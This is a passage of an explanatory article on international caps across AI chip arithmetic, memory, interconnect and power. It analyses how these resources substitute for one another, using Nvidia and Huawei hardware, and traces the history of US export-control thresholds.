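# Joint limits on AI computing hardware: capping arithmetic, memory, interconnect and power together

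## What is a joint hardware cap, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A joint hardware cap, or joint cap, is a set of ceilings on several measurable properties of AI hardware that a party must respect at once. Five properties, or hardware dimensions, matter most: how fast the chips calculate, how much data they hold, how quickly that data reaches the processor, how quickly chips exchange data with one another, and how much electricity they draw. Capping several together is meant to prevent substitution. If an agreement limits only calculating speed, a party can buy chips with more memory or faster connections and recover part of the lost performance.

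No international cap on AI hardware exists, whether on one resource or several together. At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs in the result. In November the two presidents added that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of this limits chips, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Evidence about how a joint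 cap might work therefore comes from US export rules, researchers' draft treaties and older arms agreements.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters, and training is the process of setting them. Chips multiply big grids of numbers (matrices) to produce a prediction, measure the error, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat this over an enormous body of data. For a large model, thousands of chips share the work and have to keep exchanging their adjustments. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a person types a question and the chips run it through the parameters to produce an answer. One answer takes very little computing compared with training, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that all the answers from a widely used model can together take several orders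 of magnitude more computing than its training did.

The same article distinguishes the total number of operations from operations per second, which are like the distance a car has covered and its speed. Some proposals cap the total that may go into training one model. A hardware cap limits the rate, and therefore the total that anyone can reach in a reasonable time. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft US–China treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and would prohibit clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen such chips, running at full speed at 16-bit precision, would need two years to reach the banned total.

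### The five dimensions, measured on one chip

The H100 is a 2022 data-center chip from the American company Nvidia. Newer chips are much faster, but researchers still use the H100 as the standard for comparison. The values below are from Nvidia's product page and describe the most powerful version, the H100 SXM.

| Dimension | What it measures | Unit | H100 SXM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic throughput | Calculations per second | teraFLOP per second (trillions of operations) | about 990 at 16 bits |
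| Memory capacity | Data the chip holds in the fast memory beside the processor | gigabytes (GB) | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth | Rate at which that data reaches the processor | terabytes per second (TB/s) | 3.35 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Rate at which chips exchange data with one another | gigabytes per second (GB/s) | 900 |
| Power | Maximum sustained electricity draw | watts | up to 700 |

For the first row, the product page gives 1,979 teraFLOP per second. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for grids in which at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero. Without the shortcut, the rate is half as high.

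A chip's speed also depends on precision. A chip can store each number in 16 bits (binary digits) or in 8, and with 8 it usually works about twice as fast but less exactly. US export law accounts for this with a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) takes the trillions of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second, doubles that number because each step is two operations, and multiplies by the bit length. It leaves out any speedup from sparsity. The H100 does 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits it does 1,979 trillion, which gives almost the same result (1,979 × 8 = 15,832), so a seller gains nothing by quoting one precision and not the other.

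An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100, or about 990 teraFLOP per second at 16 bits (a TPP of 15,840). Scher and colleagues use slightly different figures of 989 and 15,824, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares chips at 8 bits. The unit makes different chips easy to add up. Google's TPUv7 does roughly 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. But the unit measures only arithmetic, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ widely in memory, connections and power.

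### Why a limit on arithmetic leaves room elsewhere

Nvidia also sells an H100 NVL, which it advertises for running language models of up to 70 billion parameters. It does about 16% less arithmetic than the SXM version but has 94 GB of memory and 3.9 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Suppose that a treaty allowed each side one million H100-equivalents and limited nothing else. This is an illustrative calculation from Nvidia's specifications, not anyone's proposal:

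| | All H100 SXM | All H100 NVL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips allowed | 1,000,000 | 1,184,000 |
| Arithmetic (H100-equivalents) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Memory capacity (million GB) | 80 | 111 |
| Memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.62 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (million GB/s) | 900 | 711 |
| Chip power (megawatts) | 700 | 474 |

Both sides comply, but the second has 39% more memory and 38% more memory bandwidth in exchange for slower links between chips. It also needs less electricity, so adding a power ceiling would not have caught the difference.

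How much the extra memory is worth depends on the job. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits fills 70 GB. To generate each word fragment for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 GB once, which takes the SXM 21 milliseconds and the NVL 18. The arithmetic takes either chip about a tenth of a millisecond or less. The NVL, which is weaker under the treaty's measure, therefore generates text about 16% faster. Real services answer many users with each pass through memory, which makes arithmetic matter more, and most buyers would probably prefer the SXM for training because its links are faster. These chips are two versions of one product, and Nvidia designed neither to get around a treaty, so a designer working against a known limit could probably achieve a larger advantage.

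If all five dimensions are capped at the level of the all-SXM fleet, the side that buys NVL chips reaches the memory-capacity ceiling first, at about 851,000 chips, and has to stop there. This closes the memory gap but leaves that side with only 72% of the permitted arithmetic, because its chips have more memory relative to arithmetic than the ones the negotiators had in mind.

A joint cap sets a separate ceiling on each dimension, so a party that is below one ceiling still cannot exceed another. A cap on a composite index instead limits a single number calculated by a formula from several dimensions, so a party can hold more memory if it accepts less arithmetic, at a rate set by the formula.

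Partial versions of the joint cap already exist in regulation and in proposals. The closest in US law is a January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which applies a TPP limit and a memory-bandwidth limit together when officials review chip exports to China. Scher and colleagues propose a cap that a cluster exceeds if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents of arithmetic or more than 1,280 GB of memory. Sixteen H100 NVL chips would be under the arithmetic limit, at 13.5 H100-equivalents, but over the memory limit, at 1,504 GB. The memory limit is meant to stop developers from spreading a forbidden training run over many small clusters. Scher and colleagues still think that memory and the other properties matter less than operations per second. If they are right, the extra limits close a real but secondary gap, at least for training.

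The ratio of arithmetic to memory in chips also changes over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic performance of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic performance grows more than a hundredfold in a decade, and memory capacity and bandwidth grow roughly eightfold. Ceilings set to fit the chips available when an agreement is signed would therefore fit later chips badly.

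### Why negotiators would reach for hardware at all

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Checking them afterwards is also hard. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* concludes that current techniques for studying the inside of a model are not good enough for one party to prove its properties to another. Data and algorithms, the two ingredients of AI besides hardware, are easy to copy and hard to see.

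Advanced AI needs a great many physical chips. The UN board notes that training compute for frontier AI has doubled about every six months for a decade, that the training sites are large enough to detect, and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

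Outsiders can try to count the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That is encouraging for a treaty, but commercial sales are the easy part to count. Epoch AI's figures for China leave out smuggled chips, and a government that wanted to hide a data center would not disclose the chips in it. The count is also in H100-equivalents, so it directly covers only one of the five dimensions.

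### Algorithmic progress wears down any fixed limit

The main objection to hardware limits is that better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given result. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of a threefold reduction each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which improved algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need between 1,200 and 2,500 in four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer (the network design behind today's language models) cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own. Scher and colleagues also warn that AI that automates AI research could find such savings faster.

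Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on building verifiable guarantees into AI chips, reply that the same discoveries usually help large training runs too, so whoever has the most hardware stays ahead and can use that lead to prepare defenses before others catch up. In their view, an agreement only has to govern the moving frontier, with thresholds that the parties monitor and renegotiate.

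Whether that reply works depends on what the cap is for. If the United States and China want to keep their fleets roughly comparable, algorithmic progress does limited harm as long as both sides learn of new methods at about the same time. If they want to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, the reply doesn't help much, and the ceilings have to come down every year. Scher and colleagues have the second goal and conclude that hardware limits are not enough, so their draft also restricts research on algorithms, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Adding more hardware ceilings would not solve this problem, because a joint cap stops a party from replacing one kind of hardware with another but still lets it make up for limited hardware with better software.

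Technical definitions also become outdated. In 2006 the US government replaced the formula it used to rate computers for export. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials had concluded that the old formula could not keep up with changes in computer design and rated cheap off-the-shelf machines as equal to specialized supercomputers.

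### The price of each extra ceiling

Capping more dimensions leaves fewer ways around the limits, but it makes an agreement harder to reach and to check. For each dimension, the parties need a number, a definition and a way to inspect each other. Inspection also carries risks. The UN board warns that even basic facts about location or computing capacity can reveal strategic information. Choosing the dimensions has been hard even for regulators that don't have to negotiate with another party. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped interconnect bandwidth from its test for restricted chips in 2023.

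Power looks like the simplest of the five dimensions, but even a power cap needs a precise definition. Suppose two governments agree on one gigawatt each. That allows 1.4 million H100s if they count only the chip's rated 700 watts. But a chip sits in a server with processors, fans and network equipment, and Epoch AI estimates that an installed H100 draws 1,453 watts, excluding cooling for the building. The same gigawatt then allows only about 690,000. If a treaty didn't specify what to count, the parties could disagree about the number of chips allowed by a factor of two, far more than the 39% memory gap in the example above.

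## How far can one hardware property make up for another?

The value of extra memory or faster connections depends on what a job spends its time waiting for. The usual way to estimate this is the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson introduced in *Roofline* (2008) to help programmers improve slow software. A job needs a certain number of arithmetic operations and has to read a certain number of bytes from memory. If several chips share the job, they also have to exchange a certain number of bytes. Dividing each amount by the speed of the hardware responsible gives three times, and the job takes at least as long as the longest of them:

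time ≥ the largest of (operations ÷ arithmetic rate), (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (bytes exchanged ÷ interconnect bandwidth)

Suppose a job needs 10 milliseconds for calculation, 6 for reading memory and 4 for communication. If the hardware can do all three simultaneously, the job takes at least 10 milliseconds, and doubling the memory bandwidth doesn't help. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) adds a pessimistic estimate for a system that does one thing after another, which is the sum of the three times. Here that is 20 milliseconds, and doubling the memory bandwidth would save 3. Delays that neither estimate includes can make a system slower than both.

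### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is worth little without more of the other, and substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which a buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1% and output stays the same. An elasticity of zero means the inputs work only in fixed proportions, and an infinite elasticity means they are interchangeable.

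For a single job running fixed software, the elasticity of substitution between arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth is low. It is one half if arithmetic and memory reads don't overlap at all, and zero if they overlap completely, because the slower of the two then sets the running time. For example, a job might spend 10 milliseconds on arithmetic and then 10 milliseconds reading memory. If the arithmetic rate falls by a third, the arithmetic takes 15 milliseconds, and the job needs twice the memory bandwidth to finish in the same total time. If the arithmetic rate falls by half, the arithmetic alone takes 20 milliseconds, and no increase in bandwidth can make up for the loss.

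So most of the room for substitution comes from changing the job or the fleet. Operators can send each job to the chips that suit it, rewrite software so that it needs fewer operations or bytes, or buy more chips. A treaty has to deal with this larger elasticity, which is harder to calculate because it depends on the mix of jobs and the engineers' skill.

### An H100 compared with an H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export limits, which the US government later extended to cover it. Its specifications are very lopsided:

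| | H100 SXM | H20 | H20 as a share of H100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic at 16 bits (teraFLOP per second) | 990 | 148 | 15% |
| Arithmetic at 8 bits (teraFLOP per second) | 1,979 | 296 | 15% |
| TPP | 15,840 | 2,368 | 15% |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 96 | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 119% |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 100% |

The figures in the H100 column come from NVIDIA. Liu lists the H20's memory and 8-bit speed. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, a compilation on the personal site arthurchiao.art, gives the same values, plus the H20's 16-bit speed and interconnect bandwidth.

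When the same 70-billion-parameter model serves one user at 8 bits, each token (a word or word fragment) requires reading 70 GB from memory and performing about 140 billion operations, two per parameter.

- On the H100, reading takes 70 ÷ 3,350 = 20.9 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 0.07. The limit is about 48 tokens per second.
- On the H20, reading takes 70 ÷ 4,000 = 17.5 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 0.47. The limit is about 57 tokens per second.

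The H20 is 19% faster than the H100 at inference, with 15% of the arithmetic performance. IFP, an American think tank, likewise put the H20's advantage at about 20%. Both figures are upper limits. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that an H100 reached only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth when generating text for one user with a 7-billion-parameter model, partly because the server's main processor takes time to launch each step. Such delays matter less for a model ten times larger, but they would still reduce the H20's lead.

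Training is very different. At full 16-bit speed, 1,000 H100s would take 12 days to do 10^24 operations, and 1,000 H20s would take 78 days. Real training runs get less than full speed out of either chip, but if both lose a similar fraction, one H100 does the work of 6.7 H20s.

Which comparison is more accurate depends on the number of simultaneous users. Extra users share each reading of the parameters, so they mainly add arithmetic. Liu calculates that arithmetic becomes the limit above about 590 operations per byte for the H100 and 74 for the H20. In this example, the H20 reaches that point at 37 users and the H100 at 295. If the only memory reads counted are those of the parameters, the H100 produces more text in total than the H20 once there are about 44 users.

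But each conversation also takes up memory that the chip has to read. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 328 kilobytes per token for a model of similar size. If every user has a conversation of 4,096 tokens, the H100 becomes faster only at about 290 users, which would take several chips of either type. Small changes in the assumptions would shift that estimate a lot, because by then the two chips' times grow at nearly the same rate. The H20 is therefore better than the H100 for some inference jobs and worse for others.

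An arithmetic-only treaty would make the imbalance much more valuable. Under a cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents, a party could hold 1,000 H100s or about 6,700 H20s. The H20 fleet would have the same total arithmetic but eight times the memory capacity and bandwidth, far more than the 39% gain from the H100 NVL. It would also cost more, at roughly $80 million compared with $25–30 million for the H100s. The H20 estimate uses a price of about $12,000 each, based on an order of 1.3 million H20s worth $16 billion described by IFP, and the H100 estimate uses the prices listed in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

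### Memory in place of arithmetic

A model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage usually limited by arithmetic, and then generates the answer one token at a time, a stage limited by memory (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Extra memory bandwidth makes up for missing arithmetic only in the second stage. Liu estimates that 16 H20s would need at least 256 milliseconds to process a prompt of about 8,000 tokens for a large DeepSeek model, compared with 38 milliseconds for 16 H100s.

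Operators often process prompts and generate answers on different servers. A company can therefore buy arithmetic-heavy chips for prompts and memory-heavy chips for answers, and this mixed fleet can do better than a fleet of either chip alone. So a low elasticity for one chip doesn't imply a low elasticity for a country.

Memory can also replace arithmetic more directly, by storing results so they don't have to be calculated again. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long document or an earlier conversation. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, cite figures from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose chips each processed up to 9,213 prompt tokens per second when stored results covered 56% of the tokens. Without stored results the figure was 4,026, so storage more than doubled the rate at which the same chips processed prompts.

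The system that Zuo and colleagues built at Huawei keeps past results in ordinary server memory. AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and placed beside the processor so that data arrives quickly. A cap on HBM would not limit how many past results Huawei's system could store.

The price of Nvidia's H200 suggests roughly what buyers pay for extra memory. The H200 has the same arithmetic rate and 700-watt rating as the H100, but more memory (141 GB) and more memory bandwidth (4.8 TB/s). For the single user in the example above, its limit is 43% higher. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists it at $30,000–35,000, about $5,000 more than an H100. A treaty that counted only TPP, or only TPP and power, would treat the two chips as identical.

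Spare arithmetic can sometimes replace memory bandwidth as well. DeepSeek's V3 model guesses one extra token ahead and checks the guess in the same pass that produces the next token, so reading the parameters once often yields two tokens. Zhao and colleagues report that 80–90% of the guesses are right and that generation is 1.8 times as fast. A party with a tight memory limit would have good reason to develop such methods further.

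### Software in place of interconnect

The best evidence on weak interconnect comes from DeepSeek, which trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800, another export version of the H100, has the same memory and the same 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia cut the bandwidth of the links between chips in a server from 900 to 400 GB/s.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so each token uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the experts are on different chips and the tokens have to travel between them, which should have made slow links a serious problem.

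During training, DeepSeek's engineers avoided splitting single matrix multiplications across chips, because that requires the chips to exchange data frequently. They also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets chips work on one batch of data while another is in transit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this can overlap all of the communication with computation.

The roofline model shows why overlapping communication with arithmetic helps so much. Suppose a step needs 10 milliseconds of arithmetic and 4 milliseconds of communication at 900 GB/s. At 400 GB/s, the communication takes 9 milliseconds. Without overlap, the step slows from 14 to 19 milliseconds. With full overlap, it takes 10 milliseconds at either bandwidth. The software fully compensates for the lower bandwidth until communication takes longer than arithmetic, which in this example happens below 360 GB/s.

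DeepSeek also changed the model itself. Each token goes to eight of 256 experts, and in the setup that Zhao and colleagues describe, those experts could be in eight different servers. The links between servers are about four times slower than the links inside them. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts in at most four servers, and used the faster internal links to pass it on to the right chips. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers.

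These savings reduced the arithmetic available on each H800, because up to 20 of its more than 100 processing blocks handled communication to make up for the chip's limited links. DeepSeek also added hardware, equipping each server with eight fast network cards. A ceiling on only the links built into the chip would not have covered these cards.

In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, the chips reached about 43% of their peak 16-bit arithmetic rate and sat idle for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step. That was enough to train a leading model of the time. But DeepSeek didn't train the same model on H100s, so the results don't show how much the slower links reduced performance. The H800 was also an easy case in one respect, because its arithmetic and memory were intact and the engineers could use some of the surplus to make up for the slower links. If a joint cap restricted those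 too, the same methods would take up a larger share of the chip's arithmetic and memory.

### More chips and electricity in place of faster chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips so that they work like one large machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does the same with 72 much faster chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared the two systems, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduces their original figures:

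| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Arithmetic per chip at 16 bits (teraFLOP per second) | 2,500 | 780 | 0.3 |
| Total arithmetic at 16 bits (petaFLOP per second) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity (TB) | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Interconnect bandwidth, one direction (TB/s) | 65 | 134 | 2.1 |
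| Power (kilowatts) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |

Huawei's chip does less than a third as much arithmetic as Nvidia's, but Huawei's system exceeds Nvidia's on every measure of computing, memory and interconnect. Huawei's system fills 16 racks, while Nvidia's fills one. Nvidia now lists 13.4 TB of memory for its system, and Patel and colleagues now give a power ratio of 4.1, but neither update changes this overall comparison.

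Chips spread over that many racks need optical links, and the CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical transceivers. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia announced a 256-chip optical system in 2022 and never put it into production, because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted those drawbacks. In return, according to Zuo and colleagues, bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than bandwidth within a server.

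Huawei's tests suggest that one hardware property can make up for another in practice. The CloudMatrix generated 1,943 tokens per second per chip running DeepSeek's R1 model, compared with a published result of 2,172 for the H100. The comparison is rough because Huawei tested its own product and the H100 was serving larger batches. The effect of overlapping communication with computation is more informative about substitution. It raised generation speed by 6–9% on the CloudMatrix, while other engineers reported a 35% gain from a similar method on H100 clusters. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to the CloudMatrix's faster network, which leaves less waiting time for software to remove. To that extent, better scheduling and faster links can substitute for each other.

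Combining many slower chips gets around a limit on the speed of each chip, but not a limit on total arithmetic, because all 384 chips in the CloudMatrix would count. It also quickly uses up any allowance for memory and power. Per kilowatt, the CloudMatrix has 43% of the NVL72's arithmetic, 55% of its memory bandwidth and 92% of its memory capacity. Under the same power ceiling, the owner of the slower chips would therefore be furthest behind in arithmetic and only slightly behind in memory capacity.

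### Where substitution stops

Memory capacity sets the minimum hardware for running a model, as Ma and Patterson point out, and adding arithmetic capacity doesn't lower that minimum. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model needs at least nine H100s just to store its weights.

Stored conversations also take up memory. Liu calculates that 16 H20s running a model of this size, in one common arrangement, run out of memory at about 70 simultaneous conversations of 8,000 tokens. Arithmetic wouldn't become the limit until about 225, so faster processors wouldn't help. A software change that spreads the stored conversations differently across the chips raises the maximum about ninefold, to 644, but lowers the speed limit for a single user from 205 tokens per second to 85.

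The minimum also applies to memory in general rather than to HBM specifically. Zhao and colleagues mention that the complete V3 model can run at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has a consumer graphics chip. That is fast enough for one person but far too slow for a large service. A strict HBM ceiling would therefore limit how many people a party could serve, and how quickly, more than which models it could run. New types of memory could weaken the ceiling further. Ma and Patterson recommend research into stacks of flash memory that would hold about ten times as much as HBM at similar reading speeds. Flash wears out with repeated writing, but this should matter less for storing a finished model's parameters because they rarely change.

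Communication delay is a separate obstacle, because every exchange between chips takes some minimum time, however little data it carries. In Liu's example of a single user on 16 H20s, each token requires 122 exchanges at 33 microseconds each. These take up 4.0 of the 4.9 milliseconds per token, and adding chips doesn't help. Better software can reduce the delay, but *Inference economics of language models* (2025) assumes that about 6.8 microseconds per exchange are unavoidable on H100s. Ma and Patterson conclude that for generation, delay now matters more than interconnect bandwidth. None of the five hardware dimensions measures delay, so two networks could be equal under a joint cap but differ considerably in use.

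For mixture-of-experts models, interconnect bandwidth can still limit how fast the model generates text. Zhao and colleagues estimate that V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second for each user over the 400-gigabit network cards that DeepSeek uses, and about 1,200 over the links in an NVL72. Both figures are theoretical, and the second is untested, but the 18-fold gap between them is much larger than any that DeepSeek's software made up for in training.

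Money and electricity set the remaining limits, which differ between countries. At $56 per megawatt-hour, a price that Tom's Hardware reports for some Chinese regions, a CloudMatrix running all year uses about $270,000 of electricity. The 72 chips in an NVL72 would cost $2–3 million at the prices in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, so using more electricity is a cheap way to make up for worse chips where the grid has spare capacity. Patel and colleagues argue that China has that capacity but lacks chips, while Western companies lack power. Chips are the harder constraint. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so one CloudMatrix uses 3,072 stacks, while an NVL72 uses 576. Replacing fast chips with many slow ones therefore increases dependence on memory supply.

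### Generation now matters for training too

A few years ago, negotiators could reasonably have treated memory as a detail. Developers made models more capable mainly by training them on more text, which depends on arithmetic and the links between chips. The models were used to generate text afterwards, once training was finished.

IFP argued in April 2025 that this division no longer held. Developers now use models to write training data for other models. They also let models "think" at length before answering, which improves the answer but requires generating many more tokens. Reinforcement learning also requires generating many tokens, because a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating these attempts a critical bottleneck.

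A simple calculation shows how much this changes the value of memory. Suppose that a reinforcement learning run on H100s spends part of its time generating, limited only by memory bandwidth, and the rest updating the model, limited only by arithmetic. The table shows how long the same run would take on H20s, relative to the H100s:

| Share of H100 time spent generating | Same number of chips | Same total TPP |
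| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 6.7 times as long | the same |
| 50% | 3.8 times as long | 0.56 times as long |
| 80% | 2.0 times as long | 0.30 times as long |
| 90% | 1.4 times as long | 0.21 times as long |

Chip for chip, the H20 is the worse choice unless generation takes up about 97% of the time, so a buyer who can get only a limited number of chips should still want H100s. The last column applies to a party that has to stay under a cap on arithmetic. For that party, H20s are never worse and can be several times faster.

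The real advantage would be smaller. Developers can generate many attempts at once during reinforcement learning because no user is waiting, and large batches make arithmetic matter more. Coordinating 6.7 times as many chips also wastes some of their computing time. Still, Scher and colleagues' view that memory matters less than operations per second is harder to defend for reinforcement learning than for the older kind of training.

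The balance between arithmetic and memory is also shifting in new chips. At 16 bits, Nvidia's A100 can do 156 operations for each byte it reads from memory, according to the specifications in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. The H100 can do 296, which fits the long trend Del Sozzo and colleagues found of arithmetic growing faster than memory. But the ratio fell to 206 for the H200 and is 281 for the newer B200. Negotiators who wanted to set a memory ceiling in proportion to arithmetic couldn't simply extend the historical trend, because manufacturers change the ratio to suit the jobs customers want to run.

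## What did US export thresholds reveal about substitution?

Manufacturers also change the balance between arithmetic, memory and interconnect to stay within the law. Since August 2022, the US government has restricted sales of AI chips to China based on what each chip can do, and it has several times changed which properties count. Nvidia responded to the first version of the rule with the A800 and H800, and to the second with the H20. These responses are the closest thing to an experiment on how skilled designers react to a hardware limit, although commerce and diplomacy also affected the results.

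Under the rules, exporters need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, to sell a chip that reaches a threshold. The bureau normally refuses licenses for China, a policy known as a presumption of denial. Below the threshold, a company can usually sell as many chips as its customers will buy.

| Date | Properties that count | How the rule combines them | What followed |
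| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Arithmetic and interconnect bandwidth | License needed if both are high | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density (TPP per square millimeter) | License needed if TPP is high, or if TPP is moderate and density is high | H20 |
| December 2024 | Bandwidth density of HBM sold separately | One threshold | H20 sales continued |
| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth | License needed for a match on either one or a "combination" | H20 sales stopped until a change of policy in July |
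| January 2026 | TPP and memory bandwidth | Easier license review if both are below a ceiling | H200 became eligible for review |

### Two conditions in 2022

The first restriction came on August 26, 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell China the A100, then its main data-center chip, or the forthcoming H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). Converge Digest (2022) reported that the letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips.

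In October, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) turned this into a rule for all companies. An exporter needed a license for a chip that met two conditions:

- Its arithmetic throughput, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length, was 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions and every connection except those to memory.

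To prevent evasion, the second condition also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher bandwidth, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by slowing the links with a software setting that the buyer could reverse. The rule also added together the arithmetic of conventional processors, simpler computing units and analog circuits, so that moving calculations to unusual hardware wouldn't help either.

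But the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid them by keeping a chip below one threshold. The H100 scored 15,840 on arithmetic, more than three times the threshold, and its links ran at 900 GB/s. The H800 had the same score, but its links ran at only 400 GB/s. The chip's standard connection to the rest of the server also counted toward bandwidth. It adds a little under 130 GB/s, since NVIDIA describes the 900 GB/s links as more than seven times as fast. This puts the H800 at roughly 530 GB/s, about 12% below the bandwidth threshold. The A800 was the corresponding version of the A100.

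DeepSeek's training of V3 on H800s showed that slower interconnect did little to reduce a chip's usefulness for training. The rule also set no limit on the arithmetic performance of chips with slow interconnect, so a company could have sold China a chip ten times as fast as the H100 without a license if its interconnect bandwidth stayed below 600 GB/s.

### "And" versus "or"

If a rule restricts only chips that exceed both limit A and limit B, a designer can avoid the restriction by staying under either limit, and will choose whichever sacrifices less performance. If the rule restricts any chip that exceeds A or B, the designer has to stay under both. A joint cap needs this second form, since otherwise a party can exceed one limit by any amount as long as it stays under another.

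"And" and "or" swap when a rule describes what it permits instead of what it restricts. "Restricted if above A or above B" means the same as "permitted if below A and below B". Negotiators therefore have to check how a draft treats a chip that is very high on one property and low on another, because the choice of "and" or "or" doesn't by itself show whether the rule restricts that chip.

Adding a property to a rule also loosens it if the conditions are joined by "and", but tightens it if the new one is joined by "or". If the 2022 rule had added a memory bandwidth threshold as a third condition with "and", it would have covered fewer chips, and designers could also have avoided it by keeping bandwidth below the threshold. Adding the same threshold with "or" would have made the rule stricter. The number of properties in an agreement is therefore a poor guide to how strict it is.

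An "or" rule can restrict hardware that nobody meant to cover. For example, the chip in a network switch does little of the arithmetic that AI requires, but it moves so much data that its bandwidth alone would be enough to restrict it. One company asked the bureau whether even the 2022 rule, which also required high arithmetic performance, might apply to components for routers and switches. The bureau replied that it hadn't intended to cover telecommunications equipment.

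A rule can use "and" to define which hardware it covers and "or" to join its ceilings. It would then apply to chips that are built for AI and that exceed any one of the ceilings. Designers could try to avoid the rule by making chips that fall outside the definition, so the definition has to rest on something they can't easily change.

### Arithmetic per square millimeter in 2023

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some chips not covered by the rule could train AI models nearly as well as those it covered. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the bureau announced that it would no longer consider interconnect bandwidth and would restrict chips that exceeded "either of two parameters". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for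 China around the parameter that the bureau removed.

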